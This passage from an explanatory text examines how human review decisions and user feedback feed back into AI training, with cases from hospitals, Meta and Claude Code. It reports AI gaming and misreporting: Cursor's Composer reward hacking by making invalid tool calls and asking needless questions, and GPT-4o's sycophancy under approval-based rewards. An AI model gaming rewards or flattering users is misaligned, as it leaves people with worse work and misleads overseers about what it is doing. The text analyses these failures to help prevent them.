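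Staff can get more from the same 500 reviews by focusing on listings that were almost flagged. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged listings scored just under the threshold and contain 80 of the 100 missed violations. If staff audit 300 of those and 200 of the remaining 8,400, the weights become 3.3 and 42, and the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 42 to about 31. They will also find about 24 bad listings instead of 5, which gives the next model more varied examples. But each violation found in the low-scoring group now counts as 42 violations, so one chance discovery can change the estimate a lot.

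### Errors that weighting can't correct

Weighting corrects for which listings got reviewed, but not for reviewers' mistakes. The 600 flagged listings still include 80 good ones labelled bad and 20 bad ones labelled good. After the audit, the weighted total of bad listings is 460 + 100 = 560, which is 60 above the true total of 500. The original count of 460 was only 40 below it. The error grew because the missed listings no longer offset the good listings labelled bad.

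Correcting those labels requires a second person to judge a sample of the flagged listings without seeing the flag or the first decision (a later section covers how to run such blind reviews). If staff relabel a random 120 of the 600, they will find, on average, 16 good listings that the first reviewers wrongly confirmed and 4 bad ones that they wrongly cleared. Each relabelled listing stands for five, so these errors scale up to 80 and 20, and the estimated number of bad listings is 560 − 80 + 20 = 500.

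This works only if the second judgement is right, and mistakes in the audit are especially harmful. If auditors mistake just 1% of the good listings they review for bad ones, they will add about five false violations. With a weight of 18.8, those add about 93 bad listings to the estimate, nearly doubling it. A marketplace should therefore check every violation an audit finds, which takes little work because there are only about ten.

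*Use of Artificial Intelligence for Analyzing Kidney Stone Composition* describes one laboratory's use of independent relabelling. Twice a week, the laboratory listed cases where its AI and its technologists had read a stone's spectrum differently, and another qualified technologist settled each disagreement. Over a year covering 81,517 spectra, the laboratory revised misreported results at nearly eight times the previous year's rate. Checking only disagreements is efficient, but it misses cases where the AI and the technologist made the same mistake, which a shared influence tends to produce.

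### Automation bias

The 80 honest sellers lost their listings partly because reviewers gave the flag too much weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. According to the report, the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

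*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the effect among medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The experts gave their own estimate first and then saw the AI's. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off 67 times. The switch corrected an initial mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560) and found that time pressure didn't make it more frequent.

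That rate may understate the problem for training labels. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right and couldn't mislead anyone, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. The experts also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the marketplace reviewer sees the score first.

Hiding the prediction can cause a different error. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians on treatment decisions with no AI prediction, with inaccurate predictions and with the inaccurate predictions withheld. Inaccurate predictions made the clinicians less accurate. Withholding them helped overall but made the clinicians more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient was fine. If the marketplace put audited listings in a separate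 queue marked "not flagged", its auditors might likewise assume the listings were fine. It would do better to mix them into the ordinary queue and hide every score.

An approval given without thought is a poor training label because it contains almost no information about whether the recommendation is good. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which proposes training clinical AI on the occasions when clinicians override it, considers a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. A simple training process would count each of those acceptances as an endorsement, so the next model would move closer to whatever the current one already recommends.

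If reviewers always agree with the model, their labels are just its own predictions under a human name. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far bias can grow when engineers train on a mixture of human labels and model outputs. Let m be the number of fresh human labels in each round, k the number of model labels, and δ the most that one round of training can add to the bias in its data. Under their assumptions, the total added bias stays below:

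(m + k) / m × δ

Suppose δ is one percentage point and the marketplace adds 600 rubber-stamped labels each round. With 500 independent labels, the limit is 1,100 / 500 = 2.2 points. With only 50, it is 650 / 50 = 13 points. The theorem assumes that both kinds of label cover the same mix of cases, which isn't true of flagged listings, so these figures only illustrate why independent labels matter. In one of the paper's image-classification experiments, retraining made the model more accurate but also increased its bias, which a team tracking only accuracy could miss.

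### Approval fatigue

Automation bias can affect a reviewer's first case of the day, whereas approval fatigue develops as people approve one harmless request after another and stop reading them closely. The largest recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in manual mode asks the user's permission before it runs commands or changes files.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are safe and a careful user would approve most of them. But users reject 39% of the longer plans that Claude Code submits for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with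 as a matter of taste.

Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

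The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides which actions to block, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

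The gap is too large to dismiss, but Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also didn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the same test, and a classifier can catch more danger by blocking more of everything. An earlier Anthropic post does give such a figure for a previous version, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from real internal use. That version missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic warned that it was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

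The August post also compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm, and people who choose different modes may also do different work.

The 910 dangerous commands that people approved matter most for training. If a company used permission clicks as labels, it would teach its next model that 86% of the dangerous commands were acceptable. The fall from 17% to 5% also suggests that a click's value depends on when the reviewer made it. A company that wants to reuse review outcomes should record how many cases the reviewer had already handled and how long each decision took, so that engineers can exclude or check the hurried ones.

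### Retraining on outcomes that a model has influenced

Hospitals have studied this problem longer than most industries because they often retrain models on patient records. When doctors act on a warning and prevent the harm, as in the earlier medical example, the patient's record shows worrying test results followed by a good outcome. A model retrained on many such records may learn that those results are harmless and stop giving the warning.

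The early evidence came from simulations. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, 2020) used intensive-care records to simulate clinicians whose trust in a model affected the labels for its next version, and found that false positives increased. The paper also warned that AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks high-risk cases above low-risk ones, can hide this deterioration. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reported that another team had simulated models that predicted death or kidney injury, using data from 130,000 critical-care admissions. After one retraining, the mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, its ability to avoid flagging patients who aren't at risk. The harm could also spread between models, since a new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already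 been using the kidney model.

A later study, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025), based its assumptions on CHARTwatch, a model that St Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since October 2020 to predict which patients on medical wards will deteriorate. The researchers surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and checked the patients' charts to estimate how often an alert prevented harm. They then simulated retraining with a range of values informed by those observations.

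The effect on CHARTwatch was much smaller than the 2023 simulation had suggested. Each retraining changed the model's AUC by less than 2%, although the losses added up over time. The difference is probably due largely to how often an alert saves a patient. In one set of simulations, the model caught 70% of patients who would deteriorate, and an alert saved 10%, 30% or 50% of those it caught. Out of 100 such patients, 7, 21 or 35 would therefore get a misleading "no deterioration" label. The hospital's experience was closest to the 10% setting. A warning system that saved more patients would add more misleading labels to its future training data.

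Colacci and colleagues also tried removing patients who had an alert but didn't deteriorate, and found that this may reduce the damage. However, it also removes the model's genuine false alarms, which the model needs to learn from.

Another proposed remedy is to model the treatment as well as the patient. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes models that predict what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment, so that a recovery after treatment doesn't look like evidence of low risk. These models need either randomised trials or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. The marketplace has a simpler problem because blocking a listing doesn't change whether the item is a weapon. Blocking mostly hides that fact, and a random audit can recover it.

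In the hospital case most like the marketplace, people assign the labels. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes how Day and colleagues retrained a clinical AI system that had already influenced human classifications. Those classifications entered the new training data and affected how well the updated model appeared to perform. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad conclude that laboratories may need independent, human-reviewed datasets to judge later versions fairly.

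Operators still have reason to retrain their models. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared schedules for a model that predicts which children a hospital will admit. Without updates, the model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while weekly retraining kept it at 0.838. Monthly retraining did about as well. Because this was a simulation, the model's predictions couldn't affect which children the hospital admitted, so they didn't influence the new labels. A marketplace that freezes its model could see a similar decline, which is a good reason to pay for labels that are safe to train on.

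### When expert corrections are the best labels

Expert corrections are often the best labels available, despite their flaws. A trained reviewer who has studied a real case will usually do better than a cheap outside annotator. For some questions, there is no better answer to wait for. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients whose neurological recovery nobody observed. It uses experts' judgments of what would have happened to these patients, treating them as imperfect but clinically meaningful. It evaluates these cases separately from those with known outcomes so that the judgments aren't mistaken for observed facts.

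The reply holds when the expert sees everything needed to answer, has to work out the answer herself, and would have received the case regardless of the model's score. *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* comes close. To get precise outlines of tumours on scans, the team had a model draw first versions, which trainee radiologists corrected and expert radiologists finalised. The radiologists could see each outline and easily adjust it, and the trainees chose which tumours the model should outline, so none were left out because the model missed them. Even so, the team used these corrected outlines only for training. Two experts drew every outline in the test set from scratch, which kept the model's influence out of the final score.

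Marketplace overrides meet fewer of these conditions. In the 10,000-listing example, reviewers overrode the flag on 140 listings and were right about 120 of them (86%). Their confirmations were right 83% of the time, so the overrides are slightly more accurate as labels. But all 140 overrides label the listing "good", so a model trained on them alone would learn only to flag less. It would also learn nothing about the 100 bad listings that no reviewer saw.

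Giving more weight to the best reviewers helps only if their mistakes differ. *Learning from Disagreement* warns that when skilled clinicians share a bias, perhaps because they trained in the same region, extra weight on their decisions makes the model learn that bias faster. A marketplace has the same problem if its senior reviewers all learned the weapons policy from the same manager. It would need someone outside that group to relabel a sample.

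## What happens when live feedback trains the model directly

Having a second person relabel old cases is slow, and by the time the labels are ready, the company may have replaced the model that produced the cases. Some companies use a much faster method. Software turns users' reactions into a reward, a number the model is trained to increase, and nobody looks at the individual cases again. Cursor and OpenAI have published accounts of training on live feedback, including what went wrong.

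### From a reaction to a new version

Suppose the invented marketplace adds a chat assistant for sellers, with thumbs buttons under each reply. A seller asks whether his brass dagger will pass review, dislikes the answer and clicks thumbs down. If the marketplace has permission to train on his reaction, the click can influence a new version of the assistant within days or even hours.

The app records the click, the conversation, and the version of the assistant that wrote the reply. Many systems also record behaviour that users don't think of as feedback, such as keeping a suggested edit or repeating a question in an annoyed tone.

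Software then converts the reaction into a score, for example +1 for thumbs up and −1 for thumbs down. Most replies get no click, so engineers may also train a reward model, a second model that predicts how users would react to any reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in its Meta AI chatbot. Users leave a heart on about 0.1% of messages, so the team built a set of one million examples in which 10% had hearts. The team counted every message without a heart as a negative example, although in most cases the user had probably just not bothered to react.

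Companies can also skip the reward model and train directly on user feedback. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compared the two approaches in live tests of a video recommendation system. Direct training raised watch time by 0.610% and video views by 0.647%, compared with 0.537% and 0.505% with a reward model. These results favour direct training, but only on measures of how much people watch, which are close to what the feedback rewarded.

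The scores change the model through reinforcement learning (RL). The assistant writes a reply, the reply earns a reward r, and training adjusts the weights roughly like this:

weight change ∝ (r − b) × ∇ log p(reply | prompt)

Here b is the average reward for comparable replies, and ∇ log p is the direction that makes this reply more likely. Training makes replies more likely if they score above average and less likely if they score below it. Han and colleagues used a simpler variant, in which the model wrote four replies and was trained on the highest-scoring one.

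Companies usually combine user reactions with other rewards, such as a score for accuracy. Suppose the marketplace uses:

reward = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × approval

One possible reply tells the seller that the weapons policy bans daggers. It scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for approval. Another praises his photographs and vaguely reassures him, and it scores 0.6 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval. If approval has weight w and accuracy has weight 1 − w, the frank reply has the higher combined score at w = 0.1 (0.75 to 0.63), but the flattering reply has the higher score at w = 0.3 (0.69 to 0.65). The order changes at w = 0.25, even though each reply's accuracy and approval scores stay the same.

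Before release, engineers test the new version. Many companies also run an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and compares how they behave with how users of the old one behave. After release, the company starts collecting users' reactions to the new version.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI agent called Composer, which edits a developer's files, runs commands and searches the codebase. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions. Cursor first used this method for its Tab model.

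Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model. Cursor's software turns those interactions into rewards and updates the weights. Engineers then run the new checkpoint through several sets of tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, and release it if they find no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Jackson and colleagues describe tests before each release but don't mention a person approving it.

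Coding agents normally train in simulated environments, which can copy a computer fairly well but have trouble copying the person who gives the agent instructions. Researchers can build models of users, but these add errors of their own. One argument for training on live use is that it avoids this problem, because both the users and their projects are real. Federico Cassano, who led research on the later Composer 2, adds in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and behave differently there.

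Speed matters because the training method works best on-policy, with data from the same version of the model that is being updated. Feedback on an older version covers replies the current one might rarely give. Jackson and colleagues say live rewards are already noisy enough to need large batches, and older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

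They also argue that live use exposes failures sooner. RL often leads to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. In a simulation, this just produces a higher score, but real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so each attempt at reward hacking in effect serves as a bug report.

The argument about simulation is a persuasive case for using live data, but it applies however quickly the data is used. The need for fresh data is the better reason to keep slow manual review out of the loop. If staff spent two weeks checking a sample before each update, the feedback would be about a model that Cursor had already replaced. They could still check a sample while the loop runs, and stop the loop if they found a problem.

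### Two faults in Composer's reward

Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer could avoid a penalty by not really attempting the task.

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are formatted requests to other software. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never brought a negative reward.

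Broken calls never earned a positive reward either, yet training made them more common, probably because each failed attempt made similar attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, so responses that training ignored could become more likely. This resembles the problem of selective labels, except that here the model's own output determined which examples entered the data. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they found the fault.

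The other fault involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, while a question earns 0. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but this reward favors asking even when the request is clear, as long as the edit has less than an even chance of being kept.

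Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had left the reward function unchanged. They caught the problem through monitoring and changed the function to stabilise the behaviour, but they don't describe the change.

This second case weakens their claim that users expose reward hacking, because a developer who gets a polite question has little reason to complain. The engineers caught the problem because they were monitoring the system, and a team that watched only the reward could have missed it.

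Training on simulated tasks can also cause reward hacking. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, the model has to rebuild a feature that has been removed from a codebase, and it earns its reward by passing tests. Cursor found that training on so many synthetic tasks could lead to unexpected reward hacking. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it used "agentic monitoring tools" to find and diagnose the problems. Avoiding live feedback would therefore not remove the need for monitoring.

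### What Cursor's results leave open

Cursor A/B tested its live training of Composer 1.5 in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. Edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%.

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error, starting rates or test length, and they don't say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. If half of all edits originally persisted, a 2.28% relative improvement would raise the rate to 51.1%, while a gain of 2.28 percentage points would raise it to 52.3%. Detecting even the smaller change would take about 30,000 independent edits in each group. Cursor handles enough traffic for that, so what the figures measure is probably a bigger concern than chance.

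Persistence, like Copilot's acceptance rate, can rise without the code getting better, for example when an agent attempts less. Suppose Composer makes 900 edits and users keep 720, or 80%. If it stops making 100 risky edits, 40 of which users would have kept, the rate rises to 680 out of 800, or 85%, even though users have lost 40 useful edits. If Cursor calculates persistence as a share of the edits made, the fault with clarifying questions would have raised this figure. Nothing in the post suggests that this explains the published gain, but also reporting the number of completed tasks would help to rule it out.

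The drop in latency also makes the results harder to interpret. Users may have complained less because they got better code or because they got it faster.

The published results also don't show that five-hour cycles work better than daily or weekly ones. Frequent releases risk a slow decline, because a test that catches only significant regressions can miss many small ones. If each checkpoint were 0.1% worse than the last on some measure, four releases a day would add up to a loss of about 11% after 30 days. Comparing each new checkpoint with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the accumulated loss.

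Users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect them to eventually return only every few hours or less often as agents take on longer tasks. Feedback would then be less frequent, but each reaction would be clearer because the user would be judging a finished piece of work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattering or agreeable answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

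The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. With the marketplace assistant, for example, giving more weight to approval can make the flattering reply score highest overall, even if the accuracy score works as before.

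The thumbs buttons may have been only one of several causes of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account is more cautious, giving an "early assessment" that each change had looked beneficial on its own but may have contributed to the problem once they were combined. It adds that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates these causes.

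Before release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It released the update because the results were good, despite its testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong decision.

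The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI judges them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had trained the model to earn thumbs up. The model was likely to score well on that measure whether or not its answers had improved.

OpenAI watched early usage for two days and by Sunday 27 April could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives with each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company releasing a checkpoint every five hours could have released nine more versions in those two days, each trained on reactions to the one before.

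OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unwelcome personality changes as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations. These promises address the main failures in its account, but outsiders can't easily check whether staff would now stop a popular update because it felt wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs a safety review before each new stage of development and deployment, but the post is mainly about dangerous actions by AI agents.

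### Changing only the weight on user reactions

Han and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that the GPT-4o case lacks. They trained three versions of a Meta model, changing only the weight given to predicted heart reactions, and randomly assigned Meta AI users to the versions. Each version answered at least one million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
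|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | None | None | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Giving more weight to heart reactions produced more of them but lowered helpfulness scores. The paper's introduction says that Meta achieved gains of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also fell. Both scores come from reward models, so they are estimates of human judgments.

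The goodbyes arose because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, particularly when a user typed something unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

More seriously, the reward model also sometimes gave low scores to replies that rightly refused a harmful request, since users rarely send hearts when a model refuses them. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counter the bias.

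The gains were small in absolute terms. A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. Han and colleagues estimate that the moderate version earned between 7 and 187 extra hearts per million prompts, but they treat every prompt as independent. They assigned users rather than prompts to versions, and one person's reactions tend to be alike, so the true range is probably wider and could include zero. The aggressive version's gain is much less likely to be due to chance.

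OpenAI's first response to the sycophancy problem included a plan to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This may help, but it would still reward what users like. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to remain active in their second week. Some people may return to an assistant because it flatters them, so this correlation can't establish that a model that earns more hearts serves people better.

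### Declared loops and silent reuse

Cursor and OpenAI chose to train on live feedback, and both tested new versions before release. Cursor's engineers could correct their scoring because they knew which signals they were using, and OpenAI could identify the likely causes of its problem within a week. When review outcomes are reused silently, as in the scheduled copying job described earlier, nobody has decided what the model should learn from them or how to test their effect. If the next model got worse, engineers might not think to examine the reviewers' clicks.

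Users may not understand a feedback loop even when the company built it deliberately. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the update to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information.

Choosing deliberately to train on live feedback doesn't guarantee a good reward either. Suppose the marketplace openly trains its screening model on live reviews, with +1 for each flag that reviewers confirm and −1 for each one they override. Of the 600 flags in the earlier example, reviewers confirmed 460 and overrode 140, for a total reward of 320. If the model stopped flagging 100 doubtful listings, 40 of which reviewers would have confirmed, its total would rise to 420 − 80 = 340. The share of flags confirmed would also rise, from 77% to 84%. A release test based on either number would approve the change, even though up to 40 more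 weapons would go on sale.

A random audit of unflagged listings could expose the loss. Engineers can train on some of the audited listings, but they should keep the rest for testing.

Once a model is trained to pass a check, that check is no longer independent evidence, because a good result may only mean that the model was trained to produce it. OpenAI applies this principle to its models' written reasoning, which it monitors for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026 it published guidelines for RL in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Under these guidelines, the automated graders that score a model's work during training should not see its written reasoning, The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Graders had accidentally seen such reasoning in some earlier OpenAI training runs, a lapse that Redwood Research examined in *A review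 of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

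## How one decision becomes a standing rule

A review decision that becomes a standing rule affects the next case without any retraining. A bad rule is easier to correct than a trained model, but someone has to notice that it is wrong and have the authority to change it. At Meta in early 2022, a mistaken rule stayed in force while reviewers overturned its results 210 times.

### A cartoon in a matching bank

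In September 2020, during protests that followed a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon in a comment. The cartoon resembled the crest of the National Police but showed three officers with batons kicking and beating a person on the ground. Meta removed the comment 16 months later, in January 2022. By then it had three views and no user had reported it.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains how one reviewer's decision became a standing rule. The Board is an independent body that can overrule Meta on individual posts. A human reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a Media Matching Service bank for content linked to criminal organisations. Such a bank is a collection of images that Meta's software looks for across its platforms.

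The software stores each banked image as a hash, a short string of data calculated from the picture. One simple method shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square that is lighter than average and 0 for the rest. Resizing the picture changes few of the 64 digits, so the software can count two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in, say, five places or fewer. This kind of hash describes only what the picture looks like, and contains nothing about the caption, who posted it or why the reviewer objected.

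When the software finds a match, Meta can choose to delete the post, add a warning screen or leave the post alone. Meta can also choose to check only new uploads or scan existing posts. A scan of existing posts presumably found the Colombian comment, since it was already 16 months old.

The invented marketplace could do the same with its listings. Suppose a reviewer rejects a sharp brass dagger and the software saves the photograph to match against other listings. If fifteen sellers use that same supplier photograph, the software removes all fifteen listings, including any for a blunt version.

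To prevent mistaken entries, Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image goes into a bank under its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. The Board doesn't explain in its decision how the cartoon passed this check, but two reviewers may have made the same mistake.

On later appeals, reviewers upheld the cartoon's removal in only 5 of 215 cases, or 2.3%. If we take that as a rough estimate of each reviewer's chance of misjudging a harmless image, two reviewers judging independently would both do so about once in 1,850 cases. That would still put about 54 of every 100,000 such images into the bank. Real reviewers work from the same guidance, so their mistakes are likely to coincide more often.

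A bank can also be hard to inspect from outside. In a public comment on the case, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2022) noted that Meta published little about the bank, which was probably an in-house database. Meta also takes part in a hash database shared through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. A mistaken entry in a shared database could lead several companies to remove the same harmless image.

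### Why 210 successful appeals changed nothing

The Colombian user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal, this time under its policy on violence and incitement. It later accepted that both decisions were wrong. Users won 210 of the 215 appeals against removals of the cartoon.

Each successful appeal restored one post but left the image in the bank, so the software could keep removing other copies. Like the reviewer of the letter opener, the people who handled the appeals could decide the case in front of them but could not change the rule. Together their decisions were strong evidence that the rule was wrong, but nobody who could change it acted on that evidence.

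Meta did have a system for passing that evidence on, an alert for banked content with many successful appeals. Oversight Board members learned that the cartoon had triggered an alert to an engineering team at about the time Meta removed the user's comment. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta had still not reviewed the image or taken it out of the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the teams responsible for judging the content.

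After the Board took the case, Meta restored the remaining posts and reversed the related penalties, which for some users included account strikes and limits on features.

Meta gave the Board the total number of removals but barred its publication, arguing that the number didn't accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The 215 appeals give only a minimum, since many people whose posts are removed never appeal. If one in twenty appealed, Meta would have removed about 4,300 copies.

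### The Board's recommendations and Meta's replies

The Board's ruling on an individual post binds Meta, but its recommendations do not. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table the company updated on 7 August 2026, gives the latest status of the three recommendations the Board made in this case.

| Recommendation | Meta's response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess banked content with high rates of appeal and of successful appeal | Implementing in part | Complete |
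| Set and meet time limits for removing content from a bank once it is due for re-review | Implementing in part | In progress |
| Publish error rates for mistaken banking under each content policy | No further action | No further updates |

"Complete" here is Meta's own judgement that it has done what it agreed to do, which was less than the Board requested. Meta explained in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, that no single team runs all its banks, so it would introduce changes bank by bank.

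Some of those changes directly address the failure in the cartoon case. Operations teams receive alerts about clusters of appealed content and can re-review an image and remove it from the bank. For some established banks, staff pull heavily appealed items for possible re-review within 48 hours, whereas the cartoon had waited a month.

The operations teams also move harmless images into "ignore" banks so that the software skips future copies. This prevents the same mistake from recurring, but it turns the correction into a standing rule. If a team put a harmful image into an ignore bank by mistake, the software would skip every copy of it.

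Meta declined to publish the error rates. It argued that matching is only one part of its enforcement system, that a later step can correct an earlier mistake, and that figures for individual banks could confuse people without more context. Later steps did correct 210 posts in this case, but they left the source of the error in place, and a published rate could have exposed that kind of failure. The Board had also asked for figures by content policy, which Meta could have produced by combining the banks under each policy. Without any such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the mistake with the cartoon was a rare accident.

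Detection has improved since then. Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) describes a system that automatically detects when banked content is matching more and more harmless posts, so that staff can review that content again. The Board says this system resulted from its recommendation on time limits, and asked for a similar one covering symbols associated with hate groups. Meta replied that the existing system covered symbols in the relevant banks. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta was still considering whether the staff who bank symbols needed more guidance.

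### A circuit breaker for rules

If staff ignore an alert, the rule keeps running. Meta told the Board that it expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses automatic action on a cluster of matching content after a small number of successful appeals, provided that successes are a reasonable share of the total. The breaker then prompts a review, and the rule stays paused if staff don't respond.

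Meta's account doesn't include exact settings, so this example assumes a breaker that pauses a rule after 10 successful appeals if at least half of all appeals so far have succeeded. About 98% of appeals over the cartoon succeeded, so the breaker would have paused the rule at about the tenth appeal, with roughly 205 still to come.

The breaker might not have prevented all those 205 removals. If one scan found most of the copies, the software would have deleted them before anyone could appeal. When the breaker trips, staff should therefore also check the posts the rule has already removed.

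The same settings would rarely pause a good rule by chance. Suppose a rule is always right, but reviewers mistakenly grant 5% of appeals. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the breaker ever trips is less than one in 50 million.

The bigger problem is that the people who appeal aren't a random sample of those blocked. Suppose a marketplace rule blocks 1,000 listings, of which 970 are really weapons. All 30 honest sellers appeal and win, while only 10 of the weapons sellers appeal, and they lose. Because 75% of appeals succeed, the breaker pauses a rule that was right 97% of the time. Before withdrawing the rule, the policy owner needs to check a sample of all the blocked listings. Meanwhile, the marketplace can hold matching listings for review to keep weapons off sale.

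A breaker can also respond too late when few people appeal. If only 2% of affected users appealed, Meta would remove about 510 copies of a harmless cartoon before the tenth successful appeal. A bad rule that removed only 300 posts would probably never trip the breaker, so staff would still need to check random samples of what each rule removes.

### What an approval covers in two coding agents

Coding agents raise the same problem on a smaller scale. When an agent asks to run a command, the user's approval may apply only to that run or to similar commands for months.

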